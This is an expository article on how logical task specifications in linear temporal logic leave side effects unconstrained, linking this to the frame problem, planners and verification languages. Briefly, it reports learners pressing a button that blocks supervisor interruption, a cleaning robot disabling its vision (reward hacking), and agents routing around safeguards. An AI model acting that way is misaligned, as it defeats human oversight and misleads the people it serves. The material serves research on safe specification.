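# Omitted Constraints and Unspecified Side Effects in Logical Task Specifications

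## How a formula becomes an objective, and what it leaves open

A logical task specification is a formula that specifies what an agent, such as a household robot, must achieve and what it must never do. A planning or learning program then searches for behavior that makes the formula true. Researchers usually write these formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Computer scientists first used LTL to verify programs, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error) later adopted it. The formula covers only what its author thought to include, so the agent can satisfy it while breaking, blocking or using up other things in its environment.

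### From a formula to a behavior

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation.

A state can include details such as the angle of every joint and the charge of the battery, but a formula does not refer to these directly. It refers to propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the parcel has arrived". A labelling function assigns to each state s the set L(s) of propositions that are true there. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes these labels as "the only channel" through which a formula can refer to what happens in the MDP. No formula can therefore refer to a fact for which nobody defined a proposition.

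LTL combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds four operators about time:

- `X lights_on` (next): the lights are on one step from now.
- `F delivered` (eventually): the parcel arrives at some step, now or later.
- `G ¬hit_person` (always): at no step does the robot hit a person.
- `¬window_open U delivered` (until): the window stays shut until the parcel arrives, and the parcel does have to arrive. After that the window may be open.

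Operators can be nested. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the classic exercise of swinging up a pendulum as `F G up`, which means that from some moment on, the pendulum stays upright.

One run of the agent yields a sequence of states. The labelling turns this into a sequence of sets of propositions, on which the formula is either true or false. Because the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce many different runs. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces makes the formula true. The standard objective is to maximize this probability, though a designer can also accept any policy whose probability is above a threshold. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well trained agents generalize across formulas, and *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent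 on many formulas, both still assume a labelling function and define satisfaction probability this way.

The right action for satisfying a formula often depends on what has already happened. A robot that must visit room A and then room B, for example, has to keep track of whether it has been to A. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine whose state records how much of the formula the run has fulfilled, and to give the policy that state as an additional input. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, point out that this translation can be double-exponential in the number of propositions in the worst case, and that a single yes or no for a whole run gives a learner very little information.

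For some formulas, such as `F goal`, no fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether they are true. Yang and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for such a formula after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment. The decisive transition may have a tiny probability p, and N tries reveal it with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any N, a small enough p brings that bound arbitrarily close to zero. The limit does not apply if every episode ends after a known number of steps, as in Bacchiani's experiments.

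### Why researchers turned from rewards to logic

The older way to direct a learning agent is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent maximizes the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones discounted. Good reward functions are hard to write. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue that nobody knows what dollar figure to put on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork, and that the figures often need changing when the environment changes.

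They support this with a small MDP. The agent earns +1 for reaching a goal and pays a penalty r for every step it spends in a bad state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads to the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. If the designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1, since a₁ always passes through one. Any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose a₂ when p = 0.1, but no penalty does when p = 0.3.

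The arithmetic is short. A reward-maximizing agent counts discounted visits to bad states. Action a₁ costs one visit. Action a₂ costs p(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5p visits on average, and it comes out ahead only if

$$r(1-5p) > 0.8p.$$

When p is 0.2 or higher, no positive r satisfies this, and above 0.2 a larger penalty only makes the wanted action look worse. A negative penalty would work at p = 0.3, but it would reward the robot for bumping into things. The formula `¬bad U goal` is satisfied with probability 0 under a₁ and 1 − p under a₂, so the same formula selects the right action in every version of the environment.

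Part of the advantage comes from memory rather than from logic itself. Littman and colleagues note that a reward that can depend on whether the agent has already reached a bad state also solves the problem, and translating a formula supplies that bit of memory. Formulas are also easier to read. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles. This task is awkward to express in numbers and easy to get subtly wrong, but a person can read the formula and see what it requires.

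None of this protects the wall or the fork. A designer who switches to LTL no longer has to choose a numerical penalty for damaging them, and can now omit them from the formula without noticing.

### Side effects and indifference

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that results from carrying out a plan and is not explicitly prescribed by the goal. In their symbolic version, the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A fact counts as a side effect if its truth value at the end differs from its value at the start and the goal did not require the difference. The definition is deliberately neutral about harm. For example, a robot that finishes its job still holding a screwdriver may be better prepared for its next task but inconvenience others in the house who need the screwdriver.

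*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical socket or the walls, and listing every such thing may not be feasible. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others, and an optimizer will cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room often reflects what people want and a disruption moves the room away from that state.

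Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on the truth values, at each step, of the propositions in the formula. Two policies that produce the same probability distribution over sequences of these values therefore satisfy the formula with the same probability, even if one of them damages the house in ways the formula doesn't mention.

Indifference alone would be fairly harmless, since a robot with no reason to go near the vase would break it only by accident. The danger is greater when breaking the vase helps the robot finish its task. Bacchiani's experiments tested a similar case in a gridworld (a toy environment of squares), where the agent has to reach a goal and one square holds a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. Learners trained on the task reward alone, which favors pressing the button, pressed it in 47 of 50 training runs. Learners trained on `F goal ∧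 G ¬button_pressed` avoided it in all 50, but they finished the task less often, reaching the goal with probability 0.5, the highest possible without pressing the button. The environment is tiny and its designers built it around that button, so someone already knew which fact the formula had to name.

In larger domains, that knowledge is harder to get. Klassen and colleagues suspect that planning researchers long overlooked the issue because they built their symbolic domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. They expect the issue to appear as planners start to use richer domain descriptions learned from data.

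### A running example

The following example is an invention for illustration, and so are its numbers. A home robot has to carry a parcel from the front door to the study. Each errand ends after a fixed number of steps. The author of the specification writes

`F delivered ∧ G ¬hit_person`

and the robot's labelling function covers ten propositions: `delivered`, `hit_person`, `vase_intact`, `door_locked`, `freezer_plugged`, `food_frozen`, `floor_dry`, `lights_on`, `cup_clean` and `window_open`. The planner finds four strategies.

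| Strategy | Satisfaction probability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the hallway, through the vase | 0.99 | `vase_intact` becomes false |
| Lock the resident out of the hallway, then drive | 0.98 | `door_locked` becomes true |
| Unplug the freezer to recharge on the way | 0.97 | `freezer_plugged` becomes false, then `food_frozen` does |
| Go round the vase and wait for the resident to pass | 0.95 | none |

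The careful strategy ranks last because it takes longer, which leaves more time for a flat battery or a collision. A planner that maximizes satisfaction probability picks the first row, sacrificing the vase to gain four percentage points. Forbidding broken vases would move the planner to the second row, but that is only the first in a sequence of patches that has its own problems.

In one run of the first strategy, the early label sets contain `vase_intact`, the later ones do not, and one near the end contains `delivered`. Checking `F delivered` means looking for a set that contains `delivered`, and checking `G ¬hit_person` means making sure that no set contains `hit_person`. Neither check uses `vase_intact`, so breaking the vase does not affect the result.

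The formula mentions two of the ten propositions. The other eight can each be true or false, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations at every step, all equally acceptable under the formula. Many can't occur (thawed food does not refreeze between one step and the next), and many are welcome, since the robot may well need to switch on a light. The number measures how much the specification leaves undecided, but not how much of that freedom is dangerous, which depends on the house.

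The table also shows a gap in the definition of a side effect. If the robot unlocks the door before the errand ends, comparing the first state with the last shows no change, even though the locked door blocked the resident for ten minutes.

### Missing clauses and wrong clauses

Both clauses of the specification above are correct, since its author wants the parcel delivered and nobody hit. But it lacks a third clause, perhaps `G vase_intact`. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) formalizes this situation simply for planning problems, where a goal is a set of facts and every state containing those facts counts as success. The stated goal is a subset of the true goal, so every outcome the person would be happy with counts as success, but so do others. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea, and the robot makes it from the nearest leaves, some poor ones at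 the bottom of the cupboard.

A wrong clause covers the right matter but gets it wrong. Suppose the labelling function marks `delivered` as true whenever the parcel leaves the robot's gripper. Dropping it at the top of the stairs then satisfies `F delivered`. Or suppose `hit_person` becomes true when the resident pats the robot on its casing, so that the formula excludes good errands. Amodei and colleagues treat a related failure, reward hacking, separately from side effects. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its own vision so that it won't find any. Fixing these cases requires changing the clause or the labelling it relies on, because adding more clauses about vases and freezers would not help.

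The line is not perfectly sharp, since one could describe the loose `delivered` as lacking a clause about where the parcel ends up. A workable test is to show the author each clause with its labelling and ask whether it is what they meant. This can catch wrong clauses but not missing ones, and asking the author directly about omissions doesn't help much either. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a question like "are you sure you only need this?" is bound to fail, because the omission reflects what the person believes about the task. Someone specifying how to make tea, for example, may not mention water because they take it for granted.

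An author can also leave out an assumption about the environment, but this kind of omission tends to be noticed sooner. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a survey of open problems in specifying autonomous systems, describes a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. If the specification doesn't assume that walls stay put, an analysis can let the walls move and hit the robot, and then report that no controller could meet the specification. The engineer sees an error message, whereas the parcel formula produces a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 and no error to reveal the omission.

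*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that harmful side effects are hard to identify at design time because they often don't prevent the assigned task from being completed. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for language-model agents, though with instructions in ordinary English rather than LTL. They took 48 computer tasks, made versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or absent, and ran five models in four software harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the rate of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. The size of that last drop partly reflects how they built the tasks, since they scored the agents against restrictions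 that some of the instructions never mentioned and stocked the workspaces with tools that violate those restrictions. The small drop in completion matters more for anyone who judges a specification by whether the job gets done.

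## The frame problem in the world model and in the goal

The parcel formula leaves eight of the robot's ten propositions open. AI researchers found a similar omission decades earlier in descriptions of what actions do. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that a person can call someone by looking up their number in the phone book and then dialing it. Their axioms gave the conditions and effects of both actions, but the proof failed because the axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear, and they had to add that it doesn't. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) retells the episode.

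A statement that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged is a frame axiom. The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what actions do without writing out huge numbers of frame axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that M actions and N facts need almost M × N frame axioms, since most actions leave most facts unchanged. Suppose the home robot has six actions: `put_down` (the parcel), `strike_vase`, `glue_vase`, `lock_door`, `open_window` and `switch_on_lights`. With ten facts, there are 60 pairs of an action and a fact. If the vase is empty and striking it leaves the floor dry, each action changes exactly one fact, so six pairs need an effect axiom and the other 54 need a frame axiom. Adding a fact that none of the actions affects, such as `rug_clean`, requires six more frame axioms. With 100 actions, 1,000 facts and five changes per action,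 there are 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms.

### Successor state axioms

The obvious remedy is to assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise, a rule of thumb that researchers call the common sense law of inertia. The rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving a chair does not change its colour, unless somebody moves it into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule, because learning of an exception should remove a conclusion, and in classical logic adding a premise never does.

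Researchers therefore built logics that let a reasoner withdraw conclusions, but these had problems too. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires at a victim. A logic that only minimizes unexplained changes allows both the expected outcome, in which the victim dies, and one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives.

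Schubert used a different approach, building on a proposal by Andrew Haas. For each kind of change, he listed the actions that could have caused it. If a robot was holding a box and no longer is, it must have put the box down or dropped it. If it only walked, it is still holding the box, so there is no need for a separate axiom stating that walking doesn't change what the robot holds. Schubert called these statements explanation closure axioms. They are compact because only a few actions can change any given fact.

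Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned the idea into a step-by-step method. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018) illustrate it in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* with a fact called *Broken*, which dropping or bombing an object can make true and repairing it can make false. The steps are the same for `vase_intact`, except that damage can make it false and repair can make it true.

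The notation comes from the situation calculus, the logic McCarthy and Hayes were using. A situation s is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. The recipe starts from the effect axioms. Two of the six actions affect the vase: `strike_vase` makes `vase_intact` false and `glue_vase` makes it true. The next step restates these as conditions on an arbitrary action a. Write γ⁺ for the condition under which a makes a fact F true, and γ⁻ for the condition under which a makes it false. For the vase, γ⁺ is "a is `glue_vase`" and γ⁻ is "a is `strike_vase`". Now assume that these conditions cover every way in which the fact can change. Then F is true after a possible action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true before and the action did not make it false:

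$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma^+ \lor (F(s) \land \neg\gamma^-)$$

This is a successor state axiom. For the vase it becomes

$$\text{vase\_intact}(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = \text{glue\_vase} \lor (\text{vase\_intact}(s) \land a \neq \text{strike\_vase}).$$

When a is `lock_door`, the robot is neither gluing nor striking the vase, so the right-hand side reduces to vase_intact(s), which means that the vase is whole after the locking exactly if it was whole before. This is the frame axiom for locking the door, and the same substitution works for the parcel, the window and the lights. Ten successor state axioms, one per proposition, replace six effect axioms and 54 frame axioms. Most of the ten are very short. For example, none of the six actions affects `cup_clean`, so its axiom is just that the cup is clean afterwards exactly if it was clean before.

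The solution depends on the completeness assumption, that the effect axioms list every way an action can change the fact. (A follow-up to Schubert's paper, *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, calls it the Generalized Completeness Assumption.) Reiter describes the solution in his subtitle as "a simple solution (sometimes)". Bacchus and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when the description also contains constraints that link facts to one another, because these can give actions indirect effects, which are a separate problem. It also fails when another agent, such as a household cat, can change the fact in ways the axioms don't list. Schubert could reason about several agents in simple settings, but he thought the approach might ultimately be limited by the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts.

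How much this matters depends on what the axioms are needed for. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) argues that successor state axioms fully capture "a toy domain at best", since nobody can list all the ways something in a real situation might change or fail to change. The same paper acknowledges that planners of this type produce sensible plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved, which seems fair if one needs a usable model but less so if one needs a guarantee.

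Schubert also shows why one should not fill the gaps in a model by assuming that nothing happened. Suppose a robot drops an object of unknown fragility. The effect axiom is that the object breaks if it is fragile enough, and the closure axiom is that if it broke, the robot dropped it. Together they correctly leave open whether it broke. Methods that minimize change would conclude that it didn't break and therefore wasn't fragile, which is a bad inference for a robot that carries people's belongings.

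Chance is easier to accommodate. Bacchus and colleagues treat an uncertain action as a set of deterministic actions, where the agent does not control which one occurs. For instance, a robot may try to advance 0.7 metres and move 0.8. Similarly, the command to drive down the hallway could result in `pass_clear` or `strike_vase`, each with some probability. The successor state axiom applies to each outcome separately, and the result is an MDP that includes the probability of striking the vase.

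### The same gap in software specifications

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *And nothing else*, found the frame problem in software engineering. A procedure's specification commonly consists of a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. This style has no brief way to state that the procedure changes nothing else, and Borgida and colleagues show that specifications can become long, cumbersome and hard to modify as a result.

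Suppose a household keeps a register of parcels and residents' addresses, with a procedure `record_delivery(p)`. Its precondition is that parcel p is pending, and its postcondition is that p is recorded as delivered and is no longer pending. A program that records the delivery and also erases every resident's address meets this specification. To exclude that program, the author has to add that every other parcel keeps its status, that every resident keeps their address, and so on for all the other variables in the register. The procedure `change_address` needs a similar list.

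Borgida and colleagues say the difficulty is worst in object-oriented specifications with inheritance, where a new class takes over the procedures of an older class and can add variables. If someone introduces refrigerated parcels with a `storage_temperature`, none of the existing lists mentions the temperature, so a version of `record_delivery` that resets it would satisfy the specification.

Their remedy adapts explanation closure. The specification's author states for each variable which procedures can change it, instead of listing for each procedure what it does not change. For example, if a resident's address is different after a procedure runs, that procedure was `change_address` for that resident, so `record_delivery` cannot change addresses. A new variable needs one new axiom instead of a new line in every procedure. Borgida and colleagues outline an algorithm that generates the axioms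 from the preconditions and postconditions, provided the specification's author has written these in a restricted language. Since the axioms use standard predicate logic, the method does not require a special theorem prover.

Another advantage, they say, is that the method reminds specifiers of things they may have left out. In the invented register, an author who reads that only `change_address` can alter an address might remember that people also move out, and that `delete_resident` must also be listed. The method gives such reminders only for variables that somebody has declared.

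The closure axiom also plays a different role in software than it did in robotics. In a robot's model, "only striking breaks the vase" is a claim about the world, and a cat breaking the vase would refute it. In the register, "only `change_address` alters an address" is a requirement. A program that erases the addresses violates this requirement without refuting it, so the programmer has to fix the program.

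### Prediction and permission

A robot's designer needs both kinds of statement and can easily mistake one for the other. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prediction, which works out the state that follows from a given state and action, from planning, which looks for actions that change the system as the agent wishes. A successor state axiom supports prediction. It can correctly specify that the vase stays whole unless something strikes it, while the goal still allows the robot to strike it.

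The difference is visible in LTL, if the labelling function also records which action the robot takes at each step. The vase's successor state axiom becomes

`G (X vase_intact ↔ (glue_vase ∨ (vase_intact ∧ ¬strike_vase)))`

where ↔ means "exactly when". A requirement to preserve the vase looks similar:

`G (vase_intact → X vase_intact)`

If the robot drives through the vase, the second formula is false of that run. The first is still true, since the vase was whole, the robot struck it, and it was broken at the next step.

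If the first formula is a true description of the house, every run that can occur there satisfies it. Adding it to the task formula therefore rules out no possible run, and every policy keeps the same satisfaction probability. The planner still chooses the strategy with probability 0.99 over the careful one with 0.95. The same holds for all ten successor state axioms together, or for any other true description of how the house behaves. To change the planner's choice, the designer has to add a formula that some possible run violates.

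Solving the frame problem for prediction does not solve it for objectives. Both problems involve too many things to list one by one, which may be why papers on side effects so often mention the frame problem. Amodei and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the two seem intuitively related. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call side effect avoidance "a version of the 'frame problem'", since an action can have too many bad effects to penalize one by one. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) comes closest to separating the two. It draws an analogy between descriptions of actions, which have to cover what stays the same, and reward functions, which tend to cover the task but may omit what the agent should not do.

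The analogy is weaker when it comes to solutions. Whether locking the door affects the vase is a question of fact, and a designer who gets it wrong can find out when the vase eventually ends up in a state the model did not predict. Whether the robot may break the vase depends on what the resident wants. If the designer forgets to ask, checking the model's predictions may not reveal the omission, because they can all still be correct.

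Reinforcement learning provides another reason to keep the problems apart. A learner that finds out by trial and error how often driving down the hallway breaks the vase needs no frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem does not come up in the daily work of researchers who use no symbolic representation. Those researchers still have to deal with side effects, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the usual way of handling them in reward functions, in which the designer modifies the reward by hand, a bit at a time, to steer the agent away from unwanted behavior.

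Even the assumption that most things stay the same causes more trouble in a goal than in a model. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with an invented property, which the encyclopedia recounts. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This causes little trouble in a model, where one line can describe the effect on all fridgeons. But if a goal penalized the robot for each fact it changed, unplugging the freezer could count as one change or as astronomically many, depending on which propositions the designer had defined.

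### A test on a STRIPS planner

STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, is a good case for testing the distinction because its model has the frame assumption built in. A state is a list of the facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds, and a list of facts it deletes, and any fact on neither list stays unchanged. Researchers call this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and Schubert showed that it is logically sound when suitable explanation closure axioms support it.

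The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* define a classical planning problem as a transition system, an initial state and a set of goal states. The frame assumption belongs to the transition system and does not affect which states the designer puts in the goal set.

The test uses the same house with nobody home, so only the vase is at risk. The vase stands in the hallway, and the route around it goes through the kitchen.

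| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pick_up` | `at_door` | `holding_parcel` | nothing |
| `drive_straight` | `at_door` | `at_study` | `at_door`, `vase_intact` |
| `drive_to_kitchen` | `at_door` | `at_kitchen` | `at_door` |
| `drive_to_study` | `at_kitchen` | `at_study` | `at_kitchen` |
| `put_down` | `at_study`, `holding_parcel` | `delivered` | `holding_parcel` |

At the start, the robot is at the door, the vase is intact, the freezer is plugged in and the cup is clean. The goal is `delivered`. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns `pick_up`, `drive_straight`, `put_down`. It correctly predicts every detail of the final state, which contains `delivered`, `freezer_plugged` and `cup_clean` but not `vase_intact`. The planner accepts the plan because it only has to check that the final state contains `delivered`.

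Searching backward from the goal gives the same plan and shows where the planner disregards the vase. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call this kind of reasoning goal regression, which finds the least that must be true beforehand for an action to guarantee the goal. The planner starts with `delivered`, which `put_down` can add, and replaces it with that action's preconditions, `at_study` and `holding_parcel`. The action `drive_straight` can add `at_study`. Before using it, the planner checks that it deletes nothing the plan still requires. It deletes `at_door` and `vase_intact`, but the only other fact required at that point is `holding_parcel`, so the planner accepts the action even though its model records that the vase breaks.

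If the designer adds `vase_intact` to the goal without changing the model, that check fails and the planner returns the four-step route through the kitchen. The model therefore already contained all the information the planner needed to protect the vase. Planners that minimize side effects use this kind of information.

The frame assumption gives an ordinary planner a little protection. The cup stays clean because no action in the plan affects it, and a planner that searches for short plans won't add an action just to dirty a cup. This protects only against side effects that require an extra action. In the hallway, the shorter route causes the damage, and avoiding it takes an extra step.

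Even with the longer goal, a mistake in the model can lead the robot to break the vase. Suppose the action table omits `vase_intact` from the delete list of `drive_straight`. Given the goal `delivered` and `vase_intact`, the planner returns to the three-step plan and predicts that the vase will survive, but the robot drives through it. Unlike the failure with the shorter goal, this one gives the designer a failed prediction to investigate.

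## Deciding whether unmentioned changes are allowed

A designer with a correct model of the house still has to decide whether the robot may make changes that no clause mentions. The permissive default allows every change that the clauses don't forbid, while the restrictive default allows only the changes that they explicitly permit. People who write LTL formulas rarely notice this choice, because the semantics of LTL already makes the default permissive.

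### The two defaults as sets of runs

Suppose the author sorts the propositions into three groups. The robot may change the free ones and must not change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, because the author never considered them. Let B be the set of all runs that can occur in the house, and for each proposition p let R_p be the runs in which p differs at some step from its initial value. Leaving aside whether the parcel arrives, the allowed runs are

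$$\text{permissive: } B \setminus \bigcup_{p\ \text{locked}} R_p \qquad\qquad \text{restrictive: } B \setminus \bigcup_{p\ \text{locked or unknown}} R_p$$

The two sets are the same if nothing is unknown. Otherwise, the permissive set may include runs that the author would have excluded, and the restrictive set may omit runs that the author would have kept.

In the parcel formula, `delivered` is free, `hit_person` is locked and the other eight propositions are unknown. The permissive default keeps all four strategies, so the planner chooses the one that drives through the vase, with a satisfaction probability of 0.99. The restrictive default removes the strategies that break the vase, lock the door or unplug the freezer, leaving only the careful one, with a probability of 0.95. In LTL, the author can apply the restrictive default by adding a clause for each unknown proposition that holds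 it at its initial value, as in `G vase_intact ∧ G ¬door_locked ∧ G freezer_plugged`. Since R_p covers every step, these clauses also exclude a strategy that locks the resident out and then unlocks the door before the errand ends.

The same clauses can make the errand impossible. Suppose it is evening and the robot cannot steer through a dark hallway. Then every strategy that delivers the parcel changes `lights_on`, so the restrictive default rules them all out. The clauses also don't distinguish between the robot's changes and other people's. If the resident opens a window, `G ¬window_open` is false regardless of what the robot did.

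### Weak permission, strong permission and fail-safe defaults

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to permit it. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, in *Normative Systems* (1971), applied this distinction to the maxim that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. The maxim is true by definition if "permitted" means weakly permitted, but if it means strongly permitted, the maxim is a substantive claim that is false wherever the authority never considered the act.

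The parcel formula only weakly permits breaking the vase, since no clause forbids it and the author never thought about it. Weak permission is enough for a planner that optimizes the formula, but the restrictive default requires strong permission for every change.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for the restrictive default. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should base access on explicit permission rather than on exclusion, because this makes mistakes easier to discover. An administrator who forgets to grant access will hear complaints from the legitimate user who was refused, but one who forgets to exclude someone may not notice, because everything seems to work. Likewise, if the parcel robot gets stuck in a dark hallway, people notice the missing permission at once. The argument is weaker when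 refusing does harm, for example if the parcel contains medicine that the resident needs that evening.

Some safety tools are permissive by design. In supervisory control theory, a supervisor is a program that disables some of a machine's actions to keep a specification true. Engineers usually want it to be maximally permissive, disabling an action only when necessary to satisfy the specification. Similarly, a shield checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces those that could violate a safety formula.

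A shield for `G ¬hit_person` computes the states from which the robot can always avoid hitting anyone, and allows every action that is certain to keep the robot in those states. When the resident is out, driving through the vase is such an action. Blocking it would restrict the robot more than the formula requires, so the shield would not be maximally permissive. Even a shield that works perfectly therefore has the same omissions as the formula.

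### What happens in four languages when a line is missing

Designers of software specification languages have to settle the same question. *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications* (Borgida, 1992) divides the proposals into notational conventions for stating frame axioms and rules in the language's semantics.

The Java Modeling Language (JML) lets programmers attach specifications to Java methods, and its `assignable` clause lists the memory locations a method may assign to. The tutorial for OpenJML, a program that checks code against JML, gives an example without this clause. The method `increment1` has the postcondition that `counter1` goes up by one. A test sets two counters to zero, calls `increment1`, and asserts that `counter1` is now 1 and `counter2` is still 0. The prover establishes only the first assertion, even though the code never assigns to `counter2` during the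 call, because a missing clause means `assignable \everything`, which allows the method to change any location. Adding `assignable counter1` lets the prover establish both assertions.

The *JML Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) notes that any implementation satisfies the default specification of a method written without one, but nobody can verify code that relies on such a method. The omission therefore comes to light when someone tries to prove something about a caller. JML is less cautious about termination. If a specification omits the clause about non-termination, JML assumes that the method terminates. The manual acknowledges that the opposite assumption would be sounder, but termination is by far the more common behavior.

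In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method with no `modifies` clause may not modify any object that existed before the call, though it may modify objects it creates itself. If the author forgets a clause that the method needs, the verifier rejects the method's body. But a loop with no `modifies` clause may modify whatever the code enclosing it may modify, and a method with no `reads` clause may read anything.

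Adding a second clause can also have opposite effects in different languages. Two `modifies` clauses in Dafny permit the union of their lists, whereas two `assignable` clauses in JML permit only the intersection, so writing `assignable i` and then `assignable j` permits no assignments. Both Dafny and OpenJML forbid writing to an unlisted location even if its value stays the same. The Dafny manual mentions that KeY, another verifier for JML, accepts such a write if the method restores the original value. Under KeY's rule, the robot could lock the resident out during its task if it unlocked the door before finishing.

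Leslie Lamport designed the language TLA+ for specifying concurrent systems. A TLA+ formula describes a step by relating old values to new ones, which are marked with a prime. The formula `x' = x + 1` allows `i` to take any new value unless the author adds `i' = i`, or `UNCHANGED i` for short. In *Specifying Steps in TLA+*, Lamport reports that almost all programmers expect deleting `i' = i` to make no difference, because in programming languages a variable keeps its value until a statement changes it. He considers this an unnatural way to read a formula, just as it would be unnatural to conclude that John is still at the restaurant when someone tells you that they had dinner with him and then went home.

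Lamport could have made TLA+ add missing UNCHANGED statements automatically, but then the meaning of a formula would depend on exactly how its author wrote it. For example, `x' = x + 1` and `x' = x + 1 ∧ i' = i'` are logically equivalent, but only the second mentions the new value of `i`, so an automatic rule would keep `i` unchanged in the first and not in the second. In a mailing-list discussion, *Writing and Maintaining UNCHANGED Statements*, Lamport estimates that these statements make up about 4% of the lines in a large specification, which he considers a small burden. Forgotten statements are also easy to catch, because TLC, a program that checks TLA+ specifications, quickly reports an error when an action leaves a variable's new value unspecified. This check covers only the variables that the author declared. *Stuttering Steps* explains that a specification of one variable allows behaviors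 in which every other variable takes any value in any state.

An LTL objective leaves unmentioned propositions unconstrained in the same way, but no tool reports the omission. TLC needs the specification to determine the next state, whereas a planner gets the next state from the MDP and uses the formula only to evaluate the resulting run. A missing clause about the vase therefore causes no error.

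### What restriction costs

A restrictive default requires a list of allowed changes, which grows with the vocabulary. If the designer gives the parcel robot the propositions `at_door` and `battery_full`, a strict reading forbids it to leave the door or use any charge. The designer has to list both propositions, along with everything else that the robot's ordinary work changes. Broad entries shorten the list, but the author can then forget to rule out unwanted changes that they allow. In an example from the Dafny manual, a class has six fields and a method changes one of them. The entry `modifies this` allows changes to all six, so the author needs five more conditions to keep the other fields unchanged.

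In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) adopt the restrictive default for safety but point out two problems with it. There may be no policy that completes the task while changing only permitted features, and if there is one, it may surprise the user by being unnecessarily inefficient.

Measurements on language-model agents are scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for such agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. The low figure reflects these unsafe detours as well as unfinished work,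 so it does not measure the restrictive default, and Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study. It does show why the share of blocked actions is a poor score by itself, since a robot that never moves would block every unsafe action but deliver no parcels.

### Asking about the changes that matter

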